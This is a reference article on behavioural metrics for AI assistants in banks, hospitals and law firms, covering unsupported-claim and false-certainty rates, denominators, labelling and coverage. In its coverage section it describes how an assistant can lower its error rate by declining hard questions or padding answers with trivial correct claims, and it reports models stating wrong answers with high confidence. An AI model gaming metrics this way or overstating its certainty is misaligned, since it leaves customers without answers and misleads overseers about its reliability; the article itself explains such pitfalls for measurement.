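# Behavioural metrics for AI assistants in regulated services

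## What the metrics measure and how a rate is built

Banks, insurers, hospitals and law firms use AI assistants to answer customers or draft text for staff. "Assistant" here means the whole deployed system, which is built on a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece). Behavioural metrics measure what an assistant does in use and what the people around it do in response. Examples include the share of its statements that the firm's own documents do not support, and the time the firm takes to correct a mistake. Behavioural metrics differ from measures of a model's ability, such as its score on a medical exam, and from business measures, such as cost per call.

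### Two forms of deployment

Some assistants answer customers directly, in an app or on a website. When a customer types a question, the system searches the firm's documents, and perhaps the customer's own records, for relevant passages. This step is called retrieval. The model then writes an answer from what the search returned, and the customer reads it within seconds, without anyone at the firm reading it first.

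Other assistants draft documents for a professional to sign. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes one at a large unnamed bank. A credit analyst uploads company filings, broker research and internal figures, and the system drafts one of the 13 sections of a credit memo, with citations. The analyst edits the draft, and a further step checks it against the bank's credit policy. A mistake in the draft does harm only if it gets past both the analyst and the policy check, so a metric based on the draft alone covers only part of the process.

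When an assistant's text goes straight to a customer, the firm may be liable for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

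In a small case about an airline chatbot, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada did not disclose how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on that. For measurement, the case implies that a wrong statement still counts as wrong when a correct link appears beside it.

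### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models. Ali and colleagues point out that benchmarks have to be portable between organisations, so they cannot settle whether a particular bank should rely on a particular assistant. That depends on the bank's documents, its credit policy and how much time its reviewers have. They define the system under test as the model together with its prompts (the standing instructions it receives), retrieval, tools, guardrails and human reviewers. By this definition, two banks that use the same model but review its drafts differently have different systems, and a change to any component is a reason to measure again.

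Flanagan, Das and colleagues (2025), writing from the bank BNY, make a similar complaint in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs*. They argue that laboratories ask whether the model can solve the test, while a firm needs to know whether the system gives reliable, auditable output under real conditions. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, also argue that evaluation should shift its focus from the model to the system around it.

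In the credit-memo pilot, human graders found a "hallucination rate" of 1.6% with Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.2% with Meta's Llama 4. These rates describe whole systems, but they are easily mistaken for rates of the models. The bank kept no record of whether everything else was the same for both models, and Ali and colleagues say the difference cannot be attributed to the models alone. Nor did the bank record how many sentences the graders read, so a rate of 1.6% could be one sentence in 62 or 16 in 1,000.

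Tests before release are also limited because most take place in controlled settings, and the same question can draw different answers on different occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST. Ali and colleagues cite a benchmark in which AI agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single try might succeed on all of eight tries only 25% of the time.

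### The parts of a rate

A fictional retail bank has an assistant that gives customers 10,000 answers a week. Real answers vary in length, but for simplicity each one here contains four claims, which makes 40,000 claims a week. A claim is one statement that a reviewer can check on its own, such as "the account costs £5 a month". Reviewers check claims against an evidence set, which here consists of the bank's product terms, its fee tables and the customer's account record. The assistant also drafts replies to written complaints, which staff check before sending.

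Any rate the bank reports has six parts, and someone has to choose each one. The bank might make the following choices for the share of unsupported claims.

| Part | Question | The bank's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as a fault? | A claim that the evidence set does not support |
| Unit | One of what? | A claim |
| Denominator | Out of how many? | All the claims that reviewers checked |
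| Sample | Which items did anyone look at? | 100 answers drawn at random, so 400 claims |
| Labeller | Who decides? | Two trained reviewers, and a third where they disagree |
| Time window | When? | One week, on one version of the assistant |

**Event.** *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), which covers AI-written reports about the contents of phones, distinguishes between claims that lack support, claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that overstate the evidence. Suppose the bank's reviewers find 8 claims with no support, 4 that the documents contradict and 8 that overstate what the documents say. By that paper's formulas, the unsupported rate is 2%, the contradiction rate is 1% and the hallucination rate, which is the sum of those two, is 3%. If overstatements are also counted, 5% of claims are faulty. In the credit-memo pilot, even a true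 statement counted as a hallucination if it came from a source outside the permitted documents, because the bank needed to trace every statement.

A rate depends on whether it counts whole answers or their parts. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tests assistants on questions about the EU AI Act, scores the same answers both ways. Each question has several criteria that a correct answer must meet. The "loose" score is the share of all criteria met, and the "strict" score is the share of answers that meet all of their criteria. The gap can be large. If 1% of the fictional bank's claims are unsupported, that is 400 claims a week. If each is in a different answer, 400 answers, or 4%, contain a fault, but if they occur four to an answer, only 100 answers, or 1%, do. If 4% of answers contain a fault, at random, a customer who asks five questions has about an 18% chance of getting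 at least one bad answer.

**Denominator.** Some claims cannot be checked because the answer cites nothing or the cited document will not open. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) keeps these claims in the denominator of its main measure, so that a system cannot raise its score by making its evidence inaccessible. If reviewers at the bank found 360 of the 400 claims fully supported but could not check another 30, support would be 90% of all claims or 97% of checkable ones. Firms can honestly report either figure if they also report the number of uncheckable claims.

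A metric's formula can also differ from its description. Ali and colleagues describe their hallucination rate as the share of assertive sentences that lack support. Most readers would take the denominator to be the number of assertive sentences, but the formula divides by all sentences. If a draft has 20 sentences, of which 10 are assertive and one of those lacks support, the rate is 10% by the description and 5% by the formula.

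The denominator matters most for errors made with confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) put questions about company finances to three small open models and counted an answer as confident if eight fresh attempts at the question all agreed with it. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 30.1% of questions, confident on 82%, and both on 19%. These figures imply that about 23% of its confident answers were wrong and about 63% of its wrong answers were confident. A report could therefore give the model's "confidently wrong" rate as 19%, 23% or 63%, depending on whether the denominator is all answers, confident answers or wrong answers.

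Flanagan and colleagues note that experts have time to read only a handful of outputs, so their sample may miss rare but critical failures. Letting customers choose the sample does not solve this. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST study warned Rao and colleagues that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A sample based on complaints is therefore a reasonable way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how common they are.

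People who label answers can push the rate either way. One risk Flanagan and colleagues list is "action bias", in which experts give generous scores, knowingly or not, to speed up a model's approval. Another is label drift, in which new guidelines change what reviewers count as factual, so the rate changes even though the assistant hasn't. Many firms now use a judge, meaning a language model that labels answers in place of a human reviewer. The judge should at least not be the system under test. At the bank in the *EnterpriseVal* pilot, the original plan for one project had the model scoring its own hallucinations, and nobody noticed until the team had to write down the measurement plan.

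A measured rate depends on the time window it covers. In a week when the bank changes its mortgage rates, customers ask different questions, so the measured rate may rise even if the assistant hasn't changed. If the bank also installs a new prompt on Wednesday, that week's figure averages two systems and doesn't accurately describe either one.

Choosing these parts is easier than recording the choice. Flanagan and colleagues list 13 ways in which a metric can fail and rate each for probability and impact. Only three are rated "high" for both: drift in the inputs, incomplete records of how the firm defined the metric, and the departure of the staff who knew why it was defined that way. The ratings are the judgement of specialists at one bank, based on its own projects. As a remedy, Flanagan and colleagues propose a central register of metrics with a named person in charge.

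### The six metrics and their names

Three of the metrics in this reference come from examining the assistant's text and its sources. The unsupported-claim rate is the share of checked claims that the evidence set does not support. The false certainty rate is how often the assistant is wrong while sounding sure or saying it is sure. Source freshness measures whether the sources behind an answer were in force when the assistant gave it.

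Two more metrics come from observing the user. The accept-without-edit rate is the share of AI drafts or suggestions that the user passes on unchanged. Control discoverability is the share of users needing a control, such as a hand-off to a human, who find it without help within a set time.

The last metric, time to recovery, concerns the organisation. It runs from the start of a failure to a stated end point, such as a return to the previous version or the correction of every affected customer's case. The choice of end point can change the figure a good deal. An Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading, 89 days after Moffatt read them. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 460 days after Moffatt read them.

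No standard appears to define any of these six names. The nearest official term to false certainty is "confabulation", which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines as confidently stated but false content. This definition describes a phenomenon but gives no unit or denominator. ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) adds definitions for generative AI terms such as "prompt" and "large language model", but not for "hallucination", although the draft uses the word.

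In February 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced a shared AI lexicon for American banks in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, because it said inconsistent terminology had made governance harder. The lexicon covers concepts, capabilities and categories of risk, and its use is optional, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues describe common terminology for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage.

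Researchers name their own metrics, and similar names often cover different quantities. "Hallucination rate" is a share of sentences in the credit-memo pilot and a share of claims in the work on phone evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six laboratories gave 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) with a confidence of roughly 80 or more out of 100. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a "high-confidence error rate" of 31.7% for Meta AI, the highest of the assistants it names. Comparing these two percentages doesn't show which models were more overconfident, because the first is a share of wrong answers and the second is a share of all cases.

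The names for acceptance metrics are also inconsistent. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) recommends measuring the share of legal AI output that a reviewer accepts unaltered, which is close to the accept-without-edit rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) computes an acceptance rate only over cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, with separate rates for good and bad advice. *EnterpriseVal* defines a still narrower "false acceptance rate" as the share of defective outputs that reviewers let through.

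The remaining names match less well. *EnterpriseVal* has a "recovery rate after tool failure", but that is the share of failures an agent recovers from by itself, not how long recovery takes. For control discoverability, the closest matches are "escalation appropriateness", also from *EnterpriseVal*, and "escalation recall", which Flanagan and colleagues mention without defining. Judging by their names, both seem to measure whether cases reach a human when they should, not whether a customer who wants a human can find the button.

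## Unsupported-claim rate

To calculate the unsupported-claim rate, a firm splits each answer into claims, decides which documents count as evidence, looks for the passage that bears on each claim, labels the claim and counts the labels. Human reviewers can do all of this, or a language model can do the splitting and labelling.

Much of the procedure comes from *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023), which studied machine-written biographies. Min and colleagues broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements containing one piece of information, and checked each fact against a chosen source. A model's score was the share of supported facts in each biography, averaged over all the biographies it wrote. ChatGPT scored 58%. Checking by hand was expensive, so they also built an automatic version with an error of less than 2% and ran it on 6,500 texts from 13 models. *OpenFActScore*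 (2025), an open-source version of the tool, lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody can dispute whether a source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and sources don't conflict. None of these is safe to assume in a bank, where a wrong interest rate matters more than a wrong opening hour and an old leaflet can conflict with the current terms.

### Splitting an answer into claims

"The account costs £5 a month and has no overdraft fee" contains two claims. If only the price is right, a reviewer labelling the whole sentence can only call it half right, so it is better to split the sentence into its two claims before labelling them.

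*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives examples of good and bad ways to split text into claims. From "The Fed raised interest rates by 0.25% in March", a splitter may extract the claim that the Fed raised rates in March. If it changes 0.25% to 0.5%, it introduces an error. Splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists" gives two trivial claims and loses the birth year, the only thing worth checking. Each claim must also make sense by itself, so "they acquired the company in 2022" needs names in place of "they" and "the company".

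How well claim extraction works depends on the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two co-authors read 410 claims that a language model had extracted, mostly from biographies and science texts. They found one factual error and 13 claims that a reader couldn't understand without the surrounding text. *MedScore* (2025) found much worse results on medical answers. FActScore's splitter cut sentences too finely, and annotators rejected 81.3% of its claims in a sample of three chatbot answers. Another splitter, VeriScore, made few bad claims but found none in 44 of 300 answers. Both faults affect the unsupported-claim rate, since trivial claims that pass easily inflate the denominator and a missing claim may be the one that is wrong.

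The metric also needs a rule for counting repeated claims. If an assistant states the wrong fee twice in one response, that is one mistake or two, depending on the purpose of the count. *TriQua* (2026) counts a repeated fact once and reports that this brings the denominator closer to that of human annotators.

The unsupported-claim rate should leave out some sentences. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* counts only "material" claims, whose truth or scope could affect what a user decides or how a reviewer judges the answer. It excludes transitions, restatements of the question and hedges with no factual content. Without a rule like this, an assistant could lower its rate by opening every answer with a correct summary of the customer's question.

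### Choosing the evidence and matching claims to it

The evidence set can be everything the assistant was allowed to use, only what it retrieved, or only the passage it cited. This choice can greatly change the result, as *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found with clinical answers. The study gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quote from the guidelines, so that a clinician could check it without opening another document.

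Zhang and colleagues then checked in turn whether each claim had a quote, whether the quote appeared in the cited section, and whether it supported the claim. Software checked the wording, and a language model judged support. The model's judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. Among claims with a genuine quote, the share with full support ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. If partial support also counted, the range was 83.1% to 100%. Outright contradiction occurred in only two of about 7,000 claims.

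Most of the shortfall came from details that the quote didn't cover. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the attached quote supported only the aspirin and the dose. Long sentences had this problem more often, though sentence length didn't explain the whole gap between models.

Of all the claims Opus 5 made, only 37.1% had a genuine quote that fully supported them, but the supported share rose to 85.1% when a judge searched the guideline sections the model had read. The unsupported rate for the same answers is therefore about 63% when measured against the quotes and about 15% when measured against the sections. The 63% figure is relevant to a hospital that expects clinicians to check claims against the quotes on the screen, while the 15% figure is the relevant one for judging whether the model is inventing things.

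A firm's own rules can also limit what evidence can support a claim. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* found that 23% of claims were unsupported or contradicted for one phone and 81% for another. The policy in the second case allowed no facts about the phone to be reported, so nearly anything a model wrote about it counted toward that rate. The gap is therefore not evidence that the models performed worse on that phone.

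Once the evidence set is fixed, each claim must be checked against a passage about the same thing. A full-year revenue figure neither supports nor contradicts a claim about one quarter. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 public companies over 12 quarters, using only a bundle of official documents for each company and quarter. Their checker compared 77,272 claims from the memos with the same bundles. Its strict rules required a passage to match the claim on company, period, metric definition, accounting basis, units and document version before it counted as evidence. The rules sometimes failed; for example, the checker compared an accurate quarterly figure with full-year evidence.

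A claim can also be supported by its cited source but be about the wrong subject. *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) tested three systems that ran on the same language model, using 150 queries about companies in six African countries. One system did a keyword search of stored pages, another searched the live web, and the third, Konexium, which Gibba founded, was an agent that planned and ran several searches. When asked about a named company, Konexium sometimes returned facts about other firms. Two human annotators marked 97% of its claims in a small sample as supported, because the cited pages did describe those other firms. The study's written rule classed such claims as errors, and under that rule the share of supported claims fell to 50%.

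A bank's assistant could easily give a customer with a basic account the overdraft terms for a premium account. A reviewer who sees only the claim and the cited page will pass the claim, because the page supports it. The reviewer also needs to see the question and know which account the customer has.

### Labels

Suppose the bank's reviewers check five claims from different answers about using a card abroad.

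| Claim | What the reviewer finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The account costs £5 a month." | The fee table lists £5. | Supported |
| "Card payments abroad are free." | They are free up to £500 a month, then cost 1%. | Partly supported |
| "Cash withdrawals abroad cost £2." | The fee table lists £3. | Contradicted |
| "Most cash machines in Spain accept the card." | No document covers this. | No evidence |
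| "Your daily limit is £400." | The account record will not load. | Not checkable |

Real claims are often hard to classify. A claim may have the right amount but the wrong date, so reviewers need a rule for which label takes priority. In the phone-forensics work, "contradicted" overrides "overstated", which overrides "supported". Even with that rule and three trained researchers, the first and second assessments agreed on only 494 of 612 claims (81%). The other 118 went to a dispute procedure.

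Inferences are another source of disagreement. Abridge sells software that turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, published by the company, discusses a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The draft note mentions diabetes, although nobody used the word. Abridge has two categories for inferences, "reasonable" and "questionable", which fall between direct support and no mention at all. An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would confidently make it from the transcript alone. A bank could use a similar test, but it would have to decide before anyone saw the results whether reasonable inferences count as supported.

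The labeller can also be wrong. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports unsupported-claim rates of 28.8% and 11.0% for Reddit's AI search, from two automatic checkers run on the same 2,000 claims.

### Unsupported does not mean false

A "no evidence" label means the documents don't support a claim, not necessarily that the claim is false. The claim about Spanish cash machines may well be true. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore separates "refuted" claims, which the retrieved passages contradict, from "ungrounded" ones, which the passages don't support but which may be correct.

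Counting a false claim as supported is more dangerous than the opposite mistake, because the metric can't reveal it. If the fee table lists £3 but the bank charges £5, an assistant that tells customers £3 has full support and gives them the wrong price. An out-of-date document has the same effect. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) formally states that, for AI agents with long-term memory, support doesn't imply truth, lack of support doesn't imply falsehood, and proof of who wrote a document doesn't make its contents true.

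A regulated firm may still want to count true but unsupported claims, as the bank in the credit-memo pilot did, but it shouldn't call the result an error rate. To find out how often its assistant is wrong, the bank needs a separate check against reality, such as comparing the fees in a sample of answers with what its systems charged.

### The rate per claim

The simplest formula divides the number of unsupported claims by the number of checked claims, but it is difficult to decide which labels belong in each number. Luo and colleagues published enough detail to show how much this choice affects the result. Their labels were verified, partially verified, unverified, refuted and not applicable (for statements outside direct factual checking). They used the refuted share as their main error rate, but the same labels for OpenAI's Codex, one of the four systems, could yield any of the following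 "unsupported" rates.

| Labels counted as unsupported | Share of all claims | Share without "not applicable" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Refuted or unverified | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Refuted, unverified or partially verified | 33.5% | 41.4% |

The share of refuted claims differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the best and worst of the four systems. If two vendors' unsupported-claim rates are compared without their label definitions, the difference mostly reflects how each vendor defines the labels.

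Some evaluators give half a point to a partly supported claim. This produces a single number but treats two harmless omissions as equal to one invented fee. It is more informative to publish a strict rate, which counts partly supported claims as failures, next to a lenient rate, which counts them as passes.

Unreachable sources cause a similar problem. Gibba and colleagues leave them out of the denominator and report them separately, so that a system neither gains nor loses when a website blocks automated visitors. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* keeps them in the denominator and also proposes reporting "assessment coverage", the share of claims with evidence that a reviewer could open and judge, and a separate count of claims with no source attached.

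Counting uncheckable claims in the total seems right for the bank, because it controls its own documents and is at fault if a fee table won't open. In the earlier sample of 400 claims, 360 were fully supported, 10 were unsupported and 30 could not be checked. The unsupported rate is therefore between 2.5% and 10%, depending on how many of the 30 lack support. Publishing that range is more honest than publishing only one end of it.

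### The rate per answer

A customer reads a whole answer, so the bank also needs the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. If each claim has probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with n claims has at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2% and each answer has four claims, that probability is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, which would be about 780 of the bank's weekly answers.

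Independence is a strong assumption because one failed search can leave a whole answer unsupported. If each affected answer contained four of the bank's 800 unsupported claims a week, the rate per answer would be only 2%.

Fewer than 2% of claims in the investment memos were refuted, but because the memos averaged about 54 claims each, roughly four in ten contained at least one refuted claim. The "if independent" column below applies the formula to each system's average number of claims per memo. Luo and colleagues give the formula but do not use it to predict their results, because they expected errors to cluster.

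| System | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Memos with at least one | If independent | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% | 1.54 |

Codex had the highest rate of refuted claims but the lowest share of affected memos. Its errors were heavily clustered, with six or more in 25 of its 360 memos. Repetition probably explains part of this clustering. Codex wrongly described figures as undisclosed 132 times, including the same sales figure in three sections of its Home Depot memo. Codex has a small advantage if an analyst will discard or recheck any memo with a fault, but it creates more work for an analyst who has to find and fix every fault.

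These figures probably miss some errors. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, so most of the contradictions the checker found were real. The number it missed is unknown, because the paper has unfilled placeholders instead of results for its audit of "verified" labels. The checker also tended to label claims about events after the quarter "unverified", since nothing in the bundle contradicted them.

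The method of averaging can also change the result. Gibba and colleagues report that 39% of Konexium's claims were fully supported when they pooled all the claims. When they calculated the share for each query and averaged those shares, the figure was 68%. A few long answers full of facts about the wrong companies lowered the pooled figure. The researchers used the per-query average as their headline figure and disclose that they chose it after seeing the labels.

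Gibba and colleagues define "unsupported-claim rate" as the share of judged claims that are either unsupported or about the wrong company. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for the share of answered queries with at least one unsupported claim. At the bank, the same set of answers could score 2% by one definition and 7.8% by the other.

### Weighting by harm

Both formulas count a wrong branch address the same as a wrong mortgage deadline. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) argues for scores that account for a claim's importance. A simple way to do this is to weight each claim by the harm it would do if wrong, then divide the total weight of the unsupported claims by the total weight of all checked claims.

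Suppose the bank gives low-risk claims a weight of 1, medium-risk claims 5 and high-risk claims 25. Its sample of 400 claims contains 300 low-risk, 80 medium-risk and 20 high-risk claims, with a total weight of 1,200. Two versions of the assistant each make 8 unsupported claims, so both have an unweighted rate of 2%. In version A, all 8 are low-risk, so the weighted rate is 8/1,200, or 0.7%. In version B, 4 are low-risk, 2 are medium-risk and 2 are high-risk, so the weighted rate is 64/1,200, or 5.3%.

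So version B looks about eight times worse, but that ratio depends on the weights, which the bank made up. With weights of 1, 2 and 5, the rates would be 1.4% and 3.2%, so the ranking would be the same but the gap much smaller. A weighted rate is hard to interpret without its weights, and the bank should also publish the plain counts for each level of risk beside it.

Abridge grades unsupported claims by severity but does not use the grades as weights. A "major" claim is one that most clinicians would expect to harm care if left uncorrected, or that has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. A "moderate" claim could plausibly affect care but is unlikely to cause substantial harm. A "minimal" claim has little or no effect. Abridge considers errors that affect care worst when they are subtle, such as a slightly wrong dose, because the clinician reviewing the note may miss them. It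 grades severity separately from support, so a claim that contradicts the transcript can still be minimal.

Abridge grades only unsupported claims, so its scale can't produce a weighted share, which also needs weights for supported claims. The scale is better suited to counts, such as major errors per 1,000 notes, but Abridge's account doesn't include any such count for its own notes.

### Warrant in legal answers

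The source cited for a legal answer must apply to the user's case as well as support the answer's wording. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on legal AI, gives the example of a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who relies on the answer on day 40 may decide not to appeal when they still have 20 days to do so.

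This answer would pass checks that the citation exists and is on topic. It might even pass a comparison of the sentence with the rule, depending on how the splitter worded the claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose scoring each consequential claim by its "warrant". The authority behind the claim must exist, support it, apply to the user's jurisdiction and facts, still be good law on the relevant date, and have the legal status that the answer gives it. An answer that presents a dissenting opinion as binding law fails the status requirement.

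The legal scheme has seven labels. Direct support, partial support, contradiction and "no address" (the source covers the topic but not the point) resemble the bank's labels. "Inferential support" is for conclusions that follow through a definition or an exception. "Out of scope" is for sources that don't apply because of place, date or status, and "unsettled" is for questions on which valid authorities conflict. A lawyer's argument for changing the law can still be warranted if the answer presents it as an argument and discloses the authority against it.

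The proposal also scores how the assistant responds. The assistant can answer, narrow the claim, ask for missing facts, warn, correct a false premise or abstain, and a good response often combines several of these. Deadlines, eligibility, custody and immigration status are among the high-risk subjects. If an assistant presents an unsupported deadline as settled law, it gets zero for its response, whatever else it did well.

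Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that labelling a benchmark of 250 prompts this way would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. They argue that quicker evaluations save time by hiding risk, but this is persuasive only if the extra labels change decisions. They accept that the case for warrant would weaken if the new scores rarely changed how systems rank. Nobody has yet tested whether the scores change the rankings of real systems. For their pilot, they wrote 18 answers by hand, containing 42 pairs of claims and authorities, and designed them to pass the existing checks easily. The pilot shows that people can apply the labels, but it doesn't measure how often deployed assistants make these mistakes.

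Part of this idea would be useful outside law with little extra work. A bank could add one field to its review form to record whether the cited terms apply to the customer's product.

### Why the rate needs a coverage measure

An assistant can lower its unsupported-claim rate by declining the questions it often gets wrong. Suppose half of the bank's 800 weekly faults are in answers about foreign transactions, which make up a tenth of all answers. If the bank tells the assistant to decline those questions, it will make 36,000 claims a week with 400 faults, and the rate will fall from 2% to 1.1%, but a thousand customers a week will get no answer. Declining may be the right decision while the bank fixes the problem, but someone who saw only the rate would conclude that the assistant had become better.

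The per-claim rate also falls if the assistant adds easy claims. Adding two correct but useless facts to each answer would bring the total to 60,000 claims, still with 800 faults, for a rate of 1.3%. The per-answer rate wouldn't change, which is another reason to report both.

*FActScore* notes that a model can score higher by often abstaining or stating fewer facts. A later tool, SAFE, added a measure of recall, based on a chosen number of supported facts that counts as a complete answer. That makes little sense for a bank, where one question may need one fact and another may need six. The expert-written criteria in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* are more suitable, with up to five required points for each question. For example, the question of when a general-purpose AI model counts as posing "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act has four required points. An assistant that correctly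 gave one of them and nothing else would make no unsupported claims but would cover only a quarter of the answer.

Nie and colleagues' results show why the unsupported-claim rate has to be reported with the share of queries answered. Their system for handling conflicting sources had at least one unsupported claim in 7.1% of its answers, against 18.6% for a basic retrieval system, but it answered 82.7% of queries and the basic system answered all of them. Per 100 queries, that is about 6 faulty answers instead of 19, with 17 queries unanswered. In principle, the refusals alone could account for the whole drop in faulty answers. But their system was also more accurate, at 81.4% against 68.4%, so refusals are probably not the only reason for the drop.

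Coverage can change which of two good systems is the better choice. In the study of African companies, 1% of the keyword-search system's claims were unsupported, against 2% for the web-search system. Gibba and colleagues measured coverage as the share of answerable questions about named companies that a system answered with a supported claim. Coverage was 63% for keyword search and 78% for web search, so most users would be better off with web search despite its slightly higher unsupported-claim rate.

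Counting refusals is not enough, because an assistant may give no answer out of caution or because it failed to look for one. Konexium gave no facts for 45 of the 66 queries about named companies because it had no function for looking up a single company and never started the research. To tell caution from failure, Gibba and colleagues first had to establish which questions had an answer on a public page. The bank can do the same by having staff review a sample of refusals and record how many of those questions were answerable from the bank's own documents.

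## False certainty rate

The false certainty rate measures how often an assistant is both wrong and highly certain. A wrong answer does more harm when it sounds certain, because the customer, or the employee checking a draft, has less reason to question it. To calculate the rate, a firm needs tests for "wrong" and "certain". Claim labels supply only part of the test for "wrong", since an unsupported claim may still be true. The firm also has to choose a denominator, and each of the three reasonable choices gives a different metric.

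### Three denominators

Suppose the bank's reviewers check 1,000 answers. They find 100 wrong answers and 760 confident ones, and 60 answers are both.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Unsure | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Those 60 answers are 6% of all answers, 60% of wrong answers and 7.9% of confident answers.

The 6% figure shows how many customers are exposed. At 10,000 answers a week, about 600 would be both confident and wrong. The 60% figure shows how often the assistant gives no sign of doubt when it should. The 7.9% figure matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a confident answer. It is not much lower than the 10% error rate for all answers, so a confident tone is only weak evidence that this assistant is right.

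Improving the assistant can make one of these figures worse. If the bank fixes 30 of the 40 unsure wrong answers, 70 wrong answers remain, and 60 of them are confident. The share of wrong answers that are confident rises from 60% to 86%, while the other two figures stay the same.

An inaccurate model can also have a low rate. Of the three models in *Confidently Wrong*, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest false certainty rate by every denominator: 5% of all answers, 15% of confident answers and about 13% of wrong ones. It was also the least accurate, with 40% of its answers wrong. The study treated a model as confident when eight repeat attempts matched, which happened on only 36% of questions for Llama.

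### Asking for a number

The simplest way to measure an assistant's certainty is to ask it for a confidence score. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* did this with one model from each of six laboratories. Each model answered 41 questions three times about a synthetic collection of finance and insurance documents, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. In the harder of two conditions, the collection also contained irrelevant documents. The 72% mentioned earlier comes from this condition, where 120 of 167 wrong answers had a score of 80 or above. Those 120 were only 17% of all answers with a usable score and 18% of answers with a score of 80 or above.

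Scores below 80 were rare but informative. The models gave only 64 of them, and 47 of those answers were wrong.

The 72% figure depends on the researcher's choice of cut-off, and would be 51% with a cut-off of 90 instead of 80. It also depends on the automatic grader, which searched each response for the expected answer and marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring after a review of the grader reduced the number of wrong answers. The share of them at 80 or above fell to about 50%, because most of the answers changed to right had been given with high confidence. Right answers usually come with high confidence, so a grader that marks some of them wrong will tend to overstate false certainty.

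The audit's results also include a "CW" column, which counts every wrong answer that a model chose to give before its search budget ran out, whatever its stated confidence. This figure is easy to mistake for a false certainty rate. In the harder condition, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had a CW of 26%, or 32 of 123 answers. Only 15 of those 32 had a confidence of 80 or above, so its false certainty rate was 12% of all answers.

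With some models, stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the small language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. On factual questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8 out of 100, and it was no lower when the model was wrong. On 68% of the questions, the model gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 80.

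Researchers often judge a certainty signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher certainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The Apple model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47.

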